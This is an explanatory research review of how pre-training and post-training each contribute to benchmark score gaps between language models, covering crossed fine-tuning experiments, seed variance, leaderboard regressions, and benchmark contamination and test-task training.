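The base model explains the pattern of biases better than the instruction data do, and about as well as any grouping the algorithm could find. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of the biases. The evidence that the base model matters more than the instruction data is convincing, but models with the same base are only somewhat more alike than models with different ones, with average distances of 1.18 and 1.33.

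Some of that looseness is due to chance. The three T5 models trained on Flan differed only in their random seed, yet they scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias. Averaging over seeds recovered part of the signal. The averaged scores correlated with those of the developers' own chat models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The team repeated the analysis on six models that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. This agrees with the main result, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so no grouping could have passed the 5 per cent significance test that the team used for the 12 models in the main analysis.

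Several features of the design limit what it can say about benchmark gaps:

- To save computing, the team trained adapters rather than all the weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The six outside models had full fine-tuning, which makes this a smaller worry.
- OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pre-training text. "Pre-training" here means everything about the base model. Llama 2 and Mistral are closer in design, but they too differ in more than their text.
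- The outcome is a pattern of biases. A model's tendency to anchor on a number need not have the same origin as its knowledge of chemistry.

### The same models on MMLU

Itzhak and colleagues used MMLU to check that their fine-tuning had worked. They published the scores for all four combinations, so we can apply the split to a real knowledge-heavy benchmark. The scores are percentages, averaged over three seeds.

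| | Tulu-2 | Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 46 | 47 |
| T5-11B | 47 | 51 |

T5 with Flan leads OLMo with Tulu-2 by 5 points. Starting from OLMo with Tulu-2, changing only the base model adds 1 point, changing only the instruction data adds 1 point, and the remaining 3 points come from the interaction between the two. Pre-training therefore gets credit for 1 point if the base model is swapped first and 4 points if it is swapped second. The Shapley split averages the two orders and gives each stage 2.5 points. The interaction is probably not zero, but its exact size is uncertain because rounding could move it by as much as 2 points in either direction and scores varied by about a point between seeds.

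Comparing only the base models would have ranked them incorrectly. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 28.6 and T5 scored 23.0, which is slightly below chance. T5 presumably had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't answer in the test's format.

The same 12 models group by pre-training when the outcome is bias, but most of their largest MMLU gap can't be attributed to either stage alone. A finding that "pre-training dominates" should therefore specify the outcome measured.

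### A hundred combinations

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) used far more models. They fine-tuned ten base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of ten instruction sets, using 1,000 examples at a time, and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, Natural Questions, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

Some effects were similar across base models. The general-purpose sets Alpaca and UltraChat usually raised scores, and mathematics data raised mathematics scores. Training on parts of Flan lowered most scores apart from Natural Questions, whose training questions Flan includes. Other effects depended on the base model. Two instruction sets could have similar effects on one base model and conflicting effects on another. Harada and colleagues found that relations between instruction sets varied significantly more across base models than relations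 between benchmarks did.

The experiments also partly explained the interaction. Instruction data tended to raise scores more when the base model already had low perplexity on it, meaning the model could predict the text easily. Topical similarity between the data and the benchmark predicted the gains less well. Since perplexity depends on the base model's pre-training data, differences in pre-training can cause two base models to gain different amounts from the same instructions.

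The team recorded the probabilities that 757 fine-tuned models assigned to text from the benchmarks, and used them to draw a map that places similar models close together. The models clustered almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by instruction data. This is weaker evidence about score gaps than it looks, because fine-tuning on 1,000 examples leaves most of a model's predictions about where they were, and a small change in those predictions can still change its AlpacaEval score by many points. Adapters and full fine-tuning put models in nearly the same places on the map, which supports Itzhak and colleagues' use of adapters.

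Harada and colleagues varied the data, the tuning method, the sample size and the length of training, but they do not report repeating any runs with different seeds. Some of the differences between base models may therefore be due to chance. Their recipes also stopped at supervised fine-tuning and left out the preference optimisation that changed Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score so much.

Several groups had released chat models specialised in reading tables, each with its own starting model and training data. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, retrained three 7B models, from the Mistral, OLMo and Phi families, on each group's data. One of the published models, TableLLM, had scored 72.5 on questions about Wikipedia tables. Trained on the same data, the Mistral version scored 76.0, the Phi version 75.4 and the OLMo version 66.8. The published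 score therefore depended a good deal on the starting model. However, all three models had already gone through general instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of their pre-training from those of their earlier post-training.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Before these experiments, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had found a way to estimate the missing combinations without training them. Their method needs a small and a large base model from one family, along with the chat version of each. To emulate a large base model with small-scale fine-tuning, it computes for each possible next token

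log p = log p(large base) + [log p(small chat) − log p(small base)] + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The bracket is what fine-tuning changed in the small model. Swapping "large" and "small" throughout gives the opposite combination, a small base model with large-scale fine-tuning.

The paper illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities below are invented but follow the same pattern.

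| Next token | Small base | Small chat | Large base | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 (the year) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Paris (correct) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| A wrong city | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Fine-tuning has trained the small chat model to answer with a place, but the model gives the two cities similar probabilities. The large base model gives Paris three times the probability of the wrong city, but its most likely continuation is the year. In the small model, fine-tuning divided the year's probability by 25 and nearly doubled that of each city. Applying the same changes to the large base model's probabilities makes Paris the most likely answer.

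Mitchell and colleagues tried this on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, pairing 7B models with models of up to 180B parameters. They used 256 requests from a dataset of everyday conversations and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user would be to find each answer satisfactory. The team rescaled the results so that the small chat model scored 0 and the large one scored 1.

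On average, the large base model with small-scale fine-tuning achieved nearly 70 per cent of the improvement in factuality. The small base model with large-scale fine-tuning improved mainly in helpfulness. One would expect these results if facts come from pre-training and a helpful manner comes from post-training, and people have often cited them as evidence for that view.

The experiment varies model size, though, and Llama 2 7B and 70B learned from the same pre-training data. The larger model's greater factual accuracy therefore came from its capacity and extra training compute. This result can't explain a gap between two developers' models of equal size.

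The formula also assumes that fine-tuning would change the larger model's log-probabilities by the same amounts as the smaller model's, because it simply adds the contribution of fine-tuning to that of the base model. The emulated answers therefore leave out any difference in how fine-tuning works on a larger model, which a real cross would measure. Final scores can still show an interaction, because a score isn't a simple sum of log-probabilities, but it would not be the same interaction that a trained model shows.

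The factuality measure is also rough. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4 and crowd workers agreed only 61 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77 per cent of them.

### Base models that look alike until the next stage

Base models and post-training recipes can interact strongly even when the base models seem equal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested this by changing only the last stretch of pre-training. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% more, from a different source: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text.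 The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the web and safety versions scored within about a point of each other on instruction following, refusal and general capability. The web version refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety version refused 88.2 per cent.

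The next stage, preference optimisation on general helpfulness data, was again the same for all versions. It made every version refuse less. Refusals fell by 32.2 points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version. This 8.2-point difference is the interaction I, if recipe a is fine-tuning alone and recipe b is fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation. The safety version refused slightly less than the web version before this stage and about 7 points more after it.

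Reinforcement learning produced the same divergence. The team trained both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, a task unrelated to refusal. They reached similar scores, 59.4 and 58.7 per cent, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 points in the safety version.

The order of the training text also mattered. Two copies of the model trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Preference optimisation then lowered scores on XSTest, one of the three refusal tests, by 34.8 points for the copy that ended on safety text and by 50.7 points for the other.

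Both models received the same preference optimisation, and the gap between them came from their pre-training, but no test before preference optimisation revealed it. An investigator who found the models level after fine-tuning, and then saw the gap open during preference optimisation, would naturally but wrongly blame preference optimisation. *How2Everything* found something similar on practical tasks, where the same reinforcement learning helped the final checkpoint of Olmo 3 far more than an early one. But those two checkpoints differed tenfold in the amount of pre-training, while Lu and colleagues' versions differed in about one per cent of their pre-training.

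The effect was smaller in models with more pre-training. With the same 500 million tokens of final text, the safety version's advantage fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pre-training to 3.0 after 504 billion, which was less than the variation between seeds, and to about 0.5 after 4 trillion. At 4 trillion, however, the final text was only 0.0125 per cent of the pre-training before it. Mid-training made up nearly 2 per cent of Olmo 3 7B's training tokens, so the result at 4 trillion does not rule out a similar effect from mid-training.

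Refusal is also very different from factual recall. These small models scored about 25 per cent on MMLU, which is chance, so the study can't show whether the last stretch of text affects what a model later learns or expresses about facts. The safety version also refused more harmless requests, so the refusal it retained wasn't simply better judgement.

### How much scores vary between identical runs

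Each term in the split between pre-training and post-training is a difference between scores, and two runs of the same recipe do not give the same score. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared recipes for fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their 1,000-question test. This 7.7-point range was wider than any difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain.

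The low-scoring run failed to give its final answer in the requested format on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the other two runs. Its score on logic problems also fell by about 20 points. Chance in training can therefore produce the kind of format failure that people mistake for missing knowledge.

The spread depends heavily on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the standard deviation across five fine-tuning seeds was about 0.3 points for recognising duplicate questions and 4.3 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), MMLU's noise was 0.4 per cent of the score, compared with 1 per cent for CommonsenseQA, although the two tests separated models about equally well.

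Testing also adds noise when a model samples its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when each of nine models was tested 20 times on mathematics competitions. One of the competitions has only 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. Repeating a test takes little compute, and averaging the results removes most of this noise but not the variation between training runs.

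### How many seeds and how many base models

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs per recipe, n, needed to detect a difference Δ between two recipes when the standard deviation between runs is σ:

n ≥ 2 × (3.24 σ / Δ)².

The factor of 3.24 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. They did not have the resources for either number of runs.

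The same reasoning applies to the four-way split if each combination has n runs. Pre-training's average credit is the mean of two differences, one under each recipe, so its standard error is σ/√n. The interaction is one of those differences minus the other, without halving, so its standard error is 2σ/√n. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting an average credit of the same size. For a 3-point effect, the formula gives the following numbers of runs per combination.

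| Standard deviation between runs | To detect an average credit of 3 points | To detect an interaction of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 2 |
| 1 point | 2 | 5 |
| 4.4 points | 23 | 91 |

The smallest run counts are too optimistic, because one run gives no estimate of the spread and two or three give a poor one. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the value estimated from three runs. Five runs per combination seem a reasonable minimum on a test with stable scores, such as MMLU. On a noisy test, most teams can't do enough runs to detect a small interaction. Itzhak and colleagues' 12 runs took 5 days each for OLMo and 10 for T5, or 90 days in all on a machine with four GPUs.

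The number of base models depends on the question. To explain the gap between two particular chat models, the two base models behind them are enough, because nobody is asking about any others. A claim about a kind of pre-training, for example that more web text raises knowledge scores, needs several base models of each kind. Two base models trained on the same recipe with different seeds also differ by chance, and extra fine-tuning runs can't average that out. If a single base model's score varies with the pre-training seed by a standard deviation of τ, and each kind has m base models with n runs under each of the two recipes, the variance of pre-training's average credit is

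2τ²/m + σ²/(mn).

If τ and σ are both 1 point, the standard error is 1.5 points with one base model of each kind and three runs per combination. Increasing the runs to a hundred per combination would lower it only to 1.4 points, while using three base models of each kind, still with three runs per combination, would lower it to 0.9.

Measurements of τ are scarce because each requires repeated pre-training. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pre-training runs at each of five model sizes and reports largely stable results, with some exceptions. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used 7B models trained with different seeds to set a minimum standard, which is that a gain from new pre-training data should be larger than the variation between seeds. Most of the crossed experiments can't be checked against that standard. Lu and colleagues, for instance, repeated the fine-tuning,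 preference optimisation and testing three times but trained each main version on its final text only once, so their error of 0.9 points on the 8.2-point interaction leaves out any variation from that last step of pre-training. They found an effect in the same direction, of 14.8 points, when they repeated the comparison on Pythia 1B, a model from another family, which makes a fluke in the original training unlikely.

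## Statistical comparisons across released models

Training every combination of base model and recipe is expensive, so crossed experiments cover only a few models. Developers and hobbyists have released thousands of language models that differ in both pre-training and post-training. Researchers can take many of their scores from a public leaderboard and use regression to find which training choices go with high scores. The sample is much larger, but the evidence about causes is weaker because nobody assigned those choices at random. A developer who pays for better text probably also has more computing power and a larger post-training budget.

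### Predicting the scores of base models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, studied 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They started from a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which predicts a model's pretraining loss L, its average error in predicting text, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

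L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D).

Researchers fit the constants N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D to the results of training runs. For a very large model, the first term is close to zero, so only more text can reduce the error. The formula treats all text alike, so it predicts the same error for any two models with the same N and D.

Liu and colleagues wanted to predict benchmark scores while allowing for other differences between models. They recorded each model's architecture and, where the developer had disclosed it, how much of the pre-training text came from web pages, code, books, reference works and academic papers. They replaced the formula with decision trees, which don't assume any particular curve. They trained the trees on two thirds of the models and predicted the scores of the rest, using either N and D alone or N and D plus whichever other features reduced the error.

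| Average prediction error, in points | Guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens only | With other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five solved examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| ARC Challenge (science exam) | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Features other than parameter and token counts reduced the error on all 12 benchmarks by 3 to 28 per cent, but that error was often already small. On MMLU, parameter and token counts removed about two thirds of the error, and the other features removed another half a point.

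The kind of text may still matter. The largest model in the sample has thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest, so size was bound to explain most of the differences, but it can't explain a gap between two models of equal size. The regression's average error of 3.5 points is also close to the 4.1-point MMLU gap between LLaMA and Chinchilla that Touvron and colleagues tentatively attributed to books, so the regression could not confirm or rule out that explanation.

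### Estimating undisclosed text from a model's own writing

Many developers don't disclose what their pre-training text contained. To estimate the undisclosed contents, Liu and colleagues had each base model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt. A model that had learned its training distribution perfectly would produce web pages, code and books in the same proportions as its training text. GPT-4o mini sorted the texts into these categories, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 85.8 per cent of 258 test documents.

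The team checked the estimates on models with openly available training text. The correlation between the estimated and actual shares was 0.916 for web text, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic text, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. However, these models were trained on only three collections, and models trained on the same collection have the same true proportions. The web-text result is therefore evidence that the method can distinguish three collections, but it does not establish that the method can estimate the web share of any model. The estimate for books is too poor to help with a claim like the one about LLaMA.

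The samples also hint at the kind of text within a category. Given an empty prompt, Qwen2-72B wrote a set of exam questions about film tickets, most with four options. The Phi and SmolLM models, whose developers used synthetic text, produced more question words than other models. A base model that writes exam questions unprompted has probably trained on many of them, which could raise its exam scores without adding much knowledge.

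### Web text and code

Liu and colleagues emphasise that models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA. One possible reason is that many of the misconceptions covered by TruthfulQA are repeated on the web. Models that wrote more reference-like text or more questions did better on ARC Challenge and on Winogrande, a test of common sense.

These results concern web text's share of the total tokens, so they don't count against the claim that more web text raises knowledge scores. Adding a trillion tokens of web pages raises both the share and the total, and the total was among the strongest predictors on every benchmark. Shares are also hard to interpret separately, since a larger share of web text means a smaller share of something else.

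Models with more code in their training data tended to score higher on programming tests and lower on several language tests, including ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. A code share of 15 to 25 per cent seemed to balance the two. Of the 92 models, 11 came from CodeGen, a family of programming models, so the result may depend heavily on how one developer trained its models.

The team then tested both patterns by training models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, varying only the mixture of text. About 8 per cent code was best for language tasks alone, and 15 to 25 per cent for language and programming together. The results for web text and TruthfulQA mostly matched the regression, although on one measure a model trained on 50 per cent web text did slightly better than one trained on 30 per cent. These models were very small and had completed only a tenth of a normal training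 schedule, but choosing which experiments to run is the right use for such a regression.

Liu and colleagues excluded every model with post-training, so their results can show which pre-training choices correlate with high scores, but not whether pre-training or post-training contributes more to a gap between chat models.

### How a shared base model creates false links

Including chat models can make two abilities seem to depend on each other when they don't. Most models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of a few popular base models, and a stronger base model tends to raise all of a model's scores.

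Suppose people have made four chat models from each of two base models. These scores are invented and listed in the same order in both columns.

| | Knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Four models made from base A | 30, 30, 34, 34 | 40, 50, 40, 50 |
| Four models made from base B | 50, 50, 54, 54 | 60, 70, 60, 70 |

Among models with the same base, knowledge and instruction-following scores are unrelated. A model that scores 34 on knowledge is just as likely to score 40 as 50 on instruction following. Across all eight models, however, the correlation is 0.88, and the best-fit line rises by almost one point of instruction following per point of knowledge. Post-training that added 10 points of knowledge would add no points of instruction following, but an analyst who ignored the base models would expect it to add nearly 10.

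Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, found that scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, follow different patterns for different base models. They hid some scores of models made from Qwen2.5-14B and tried to reconstruct them using either the whole leaderboard or only other models with the same base. In one case, with half the scores on three benchmarks hidden, the typical error was 12.4 points using the whole leaderboard and 7.0 using only the related models. The larger sample gave worse predictions because it mixed these patterns.

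### From general ability to instructions to mathematics

The leaderboard's six benchmarks were IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Jin and colleagues wanted to know whether a few underlying abilities produce these scores, and whether improving one ability improves another. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They worked out each model's base from its name, architecture and size. This succeeded for 3,360 of the 4,576 models.
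2. They found that three numbers per model were enough to reproduce nearly all the variation in the six scores. They treated these numbers as three hidden abilities, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and each benchmark score as a weighted sum of them. The weights were the same whatever the base model.
3. They compared the eight most common base models. Five had similar patterns of scores among their descendants, and the analysis continued with those, a total of more than 1,500 models.
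4. Within each group of models that share a base, they used independent component analysis, which looks for separate sources of variation behind a set of measurements. Each source might correspond to something that fine-tuning changes.
5. They tried every way of ordering the sources and kept the ordering that best fitted a hierarchy, in which each ability depends on its own source and on earlier abilities. The weights between abilities could differ from one base model to another.

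The same hierarchy of abilities fitted four of the five base models well: Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The first ability tracked BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, so Jin and colleagues call it general problem-solving. It influenced instruction following, which influenced mathematics. A one-unit increase in instruction following raised mathematics by about 0.3 units in the Llama models and by between 0.5 and 0.6 in the Qwen models.

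In the fitted equations, 62 to 86 per cent of the variation in instruction following among models with the same base still came from a source specific to instruction following, and the rest came from general ability. This fits the idea that post-training can change how well a model follows instructions without changing much else. However, the "instruction following" label is imprecise, because the factor gives nearly as much weight to MATH scores (0.77) as to IFEval scores (0.93).

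To test the hierarchy, the team fine-tuned several base models on about 500 IFEval prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. Two of the base models are similar in size, so the test also shows how identical fine-tuning affects the gaps between them.

| Score, per cent | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, base models | 33 | 44 | 11 |
| MMLU-Pro, after fine-tuning | 33 | 44 | 11 |
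| IFEval, base models | 12 | 33 | 21 |
| IFEval, after fine-tuning | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| MATH, base models | 5 | 23 | 18 |
| MATH, after fine-tuning | 5 | 28 | 23 |

The gap on the exam stayed the same, while the gap in instruction following closed completely. This fits the view that pre-training caused the exam gap and a lack of post-training caused the instruction-following gap. But the team trained on the instruction-following test's own prompts, so the closed gap is weak evidence about following instructions in general.

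The mathematics results only partly support the hierarchy. Scores on MATH rose by 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3 points for Qwen2.5-14B, but did not change for Llama 3 8B, for which the fitted weights imply a gain of about 10 points. Gemma 2 9B, which was not one of the four base models, gained 47 points on IFEval and lost one point on MATH.

### Adding post-training to the regression

The hierarchy describes how abilities relate to one another, and does not divide a gap between the two training stages. Jin and colleagues came closer to that with a separate estimate. They compared fine-tuned and base models with the same amount of pre-training compute, then averaged the differences over all levels of compute. If C is the compute, the average score with fine-tuning is

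∫ E[score | fine-tuned, log C = x] p(x) dx,

where p(x) describes how common each level of compute is among the models. Subtracting the same average for base models gives the estimated effect of fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Estimated effect of fine-tuning, in points |
|---|---|
| IFEval | +13.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | +3.7 |
| MuSR | +1.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.9 |
| GPQA | −2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | −4.4 |

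Fine-tuning was associated with much better instruction following and slightly worse exam scores. The team warns that these are effects of fine-tuning only if people fine-tuned different base models in comparable ways. If people who wanted a mathematics model tended to choose Qwen because it responds well to mathematics training, the +3.7 would partly reflect that choice.

The estimate also treats post-training as a yes-or-no feature, so it does not distinguish a hobbyist's afternoon of fine-tuning from a large developer's full programme. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, approached this problem by looking at the best post-trained models instead of the average. Using about 7,000 models, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that only 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed at each level of pre-training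 compute.

Developers' base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH. Over the study period, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH but only from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear advantage. If even the best post-training recipes add little to scores on an exam like MMLU-Pro, a wide gap between two chat models on such an exam is more likely to come from their base models.

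The leaderboard's scoring method limits this conclusion. On MMLU-Pro, it compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, so the model produces no reasoning before it is scored. Such reasoning accounted for much of the exam gain from post-training in Olmo 3 Think. The boundary also depends on compute alone, so Zhang and colleagues can't separate the value of extra text from that of longer training.

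Who made a model is a rough proxy for how it was trained. *AI Cartography* (2026) divided the variation in scores across more than 4,000 leaderboard models by source. In one statistical model, the contributor who submitted the model accounted for 8.6 per cent of the variation and its architecture for 4.2 per cent. In another, the figures were 7.8 and 6.3 per cent. The larger share for contributors is not clear evidence that post-training matters more. Many contributors fine-tune other people's base models, but they also choose which base model to use, and an architecture can include many base models trained on different text. To weigh the two stages, a regression would need the number and kind of instructions, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning tasks used to train each model, which none of these studies has.

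### Causes missing from the data

An unrecorded difference between developers can make an ingredient look more valuable than it is. Suppose that doubling the pre-training text adds 2 points to a score, doubling the post-training budget adds 3, and developers who double the text also double the budget on average. A regression that includes only the text will estimate its effect as 5 points per doubling. In general, if the recorded ingredient has a true effect of b, and the unrecorded one has an effect of c and rises by d for each unit of the recorded one, the regression estimates b + c × d.

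Recording both the pre-training data and the post-training alignment of each model may not be enough to separate their effects. If the two have a correlation of 0.95 across developers, the uncertainty about each effect is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, and making up for that takes about ten times as many models.

The same problem affects studies that predict chat models' scores from their base models. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tested ten base models on parts of programming tasks and compared the results with the published scores of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The correlation between the two rankings was as high as 0.964. Pre-training may well explain this agreement, but the rankings would also agree if the developers with the best base models had the best post-training teams.

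The quality of the pre-training text is probably the most important omission. Liu and colleagues could record that 70 per cent of a model's text came from the web, but not whether the developer had kept good pages or bad ones. That information is often unavailable. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored model releases on 24 indicators of how much the developer disclosed about pre-training. The first Llama met 10, Llama 3.1 met 8 and Qwen 2.5 met 3. Three of the four base models in Jin and colleagues' hierarchy come from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 releases.

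### Thousands of models, few independent cases

The number of models on a leaderboard exaggerates how much it can reveal about pre-training. Jin and colleagues' data included 332 models made from Qwen2.5-14B, all with the same pre-training. If n models from one base have scores that correlate at ρ with each other, their average carries as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent models. With n = 332 and ρ = 0.5, that comes to about two. The other 330 are useful for studying fine-tuning, but for a question about pre-training text they are nearly worthless. The hierarchy rests on more than a thousand chat models and only four base models.

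Related models are also a problem in Liu and colleagues' study of base models. Seventeen of its 92 models belong to the Pythia family, all trained on the same collection of text, with or without its duplicates. If the decision trees are trained on one Pythia model and tested on a very similar one, their predictions will look better than they would for an unfamiliar family.

When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models to their original four, the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the link between those two depends on the choice of base models. The link from instruction following to mathematics was more stable.

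### What the mathematics assumes

The hierarchy also depends on assumptions about how abilities produce scores. A weighted sum implies that a given improvement in ability always adds the same number of points. That can't hold near the top of a test, where few questions are left to get right, which is why Zhang and colleagues used S-shaped curves. The method also allows influence in only one direction. If mathematics practice improves instruction following and instruction-following practice improves mathematics, no ordering of the abilities will be correct.

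It also isn't clear how many abilities there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one general factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variation. The largest of Jin and colleagues' three components explained almost the same share, 76 per cent. Epoch AI relies on the same pattern when it combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that the leaderboard seems to rank models on one characteristic, but cautions that such a factor is not strictly a cause. It may just summarise the fact that developers who do well on one benchmark do well on the others.

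Time is another common cause. Jin and colleagues found that the pattern of scores among models uploaded in 2022 and 2023 differed sharply from the pattern in 2024 and 2025, but was similar within each two-year period. Both base models and developers' habits changed over that time, and earlier research had found that training aimed at the benchmarks became more common after November 2023.

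## Training for the test as a third explanation

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), the earlier research on November 2023, proposes a third explanation for benchmark gaps. Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's task or format to choose training data. For example, a developer who knows that MMLU is a multiple-choice exam might train a model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams. The model gets better at picking the right letter, although none of the questions came from MMLU.

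Contamination, unlike training on the test task, means that the training data contain test items or near copies of them. Researchers agree that test items don't belong there, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Either one can create a gap between two chat models whose web text and alignment were equally good.

### Where test preparation enters

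Training on the test task can happen at any stage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen's pre-training, and that Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pre-training text to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the pre-training mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing candidate mixtures on benchmarks. The mid-training mixtures compared in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) include the Flan instruction tasks and a set of general-knowledge questions. Many popular instruction sets used in post-training contain questions from benchmarks' training sets.

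Contamination is just as widespread. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a 1 per cent sample of Olmo 3's pre-training text and its post-training data for "semantic duplicates". These are training items worded differently from a test item but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, with some in the data for each stage. The best standard filter removed only 6.5 per cent of the duplicates of one benchmark and almost none of MBPP's. The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. Outsiders could find this contamination only because Olmo's data are public, so other models' data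 may well be at least as contaminated.

Training on a benchmark's items can, like training on its task, improve a model's performance on the whole benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent on both halves. In a more realistic test, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with rewritten items, and three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than they did after clean fine-tuning.

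Exam questions in mid-training may cause a benchmark gap between two base models that would normally be attributed to web text. Practice for one test during post-training may also cause a gap, even if general-purpose alignment contributes nothing to it.

### The advantage of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They chose November 2023 as a dividing line because developers' reports began to mention instruction data and similar practices in pre-training at about that time. They then fitted

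A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute, c_e is the log compute at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. The coefficient θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

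The team could not retrain 56 models without the test preparation, so they gave every model more of it. Before testing on MMLU, they fine-tuned each model on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. If some models had already been trained on the task and gain little from more training, the others should catch up.

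| Benchmark | Lead of newer base models, in points | Size of the gap after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After fine-tuning, the first four gaps were no longer statistically significant, and the MMLU gap slightly favored the older models. Among 36 chat models, newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all 36 equally reduced these gaps to 0.1 and 2.7.

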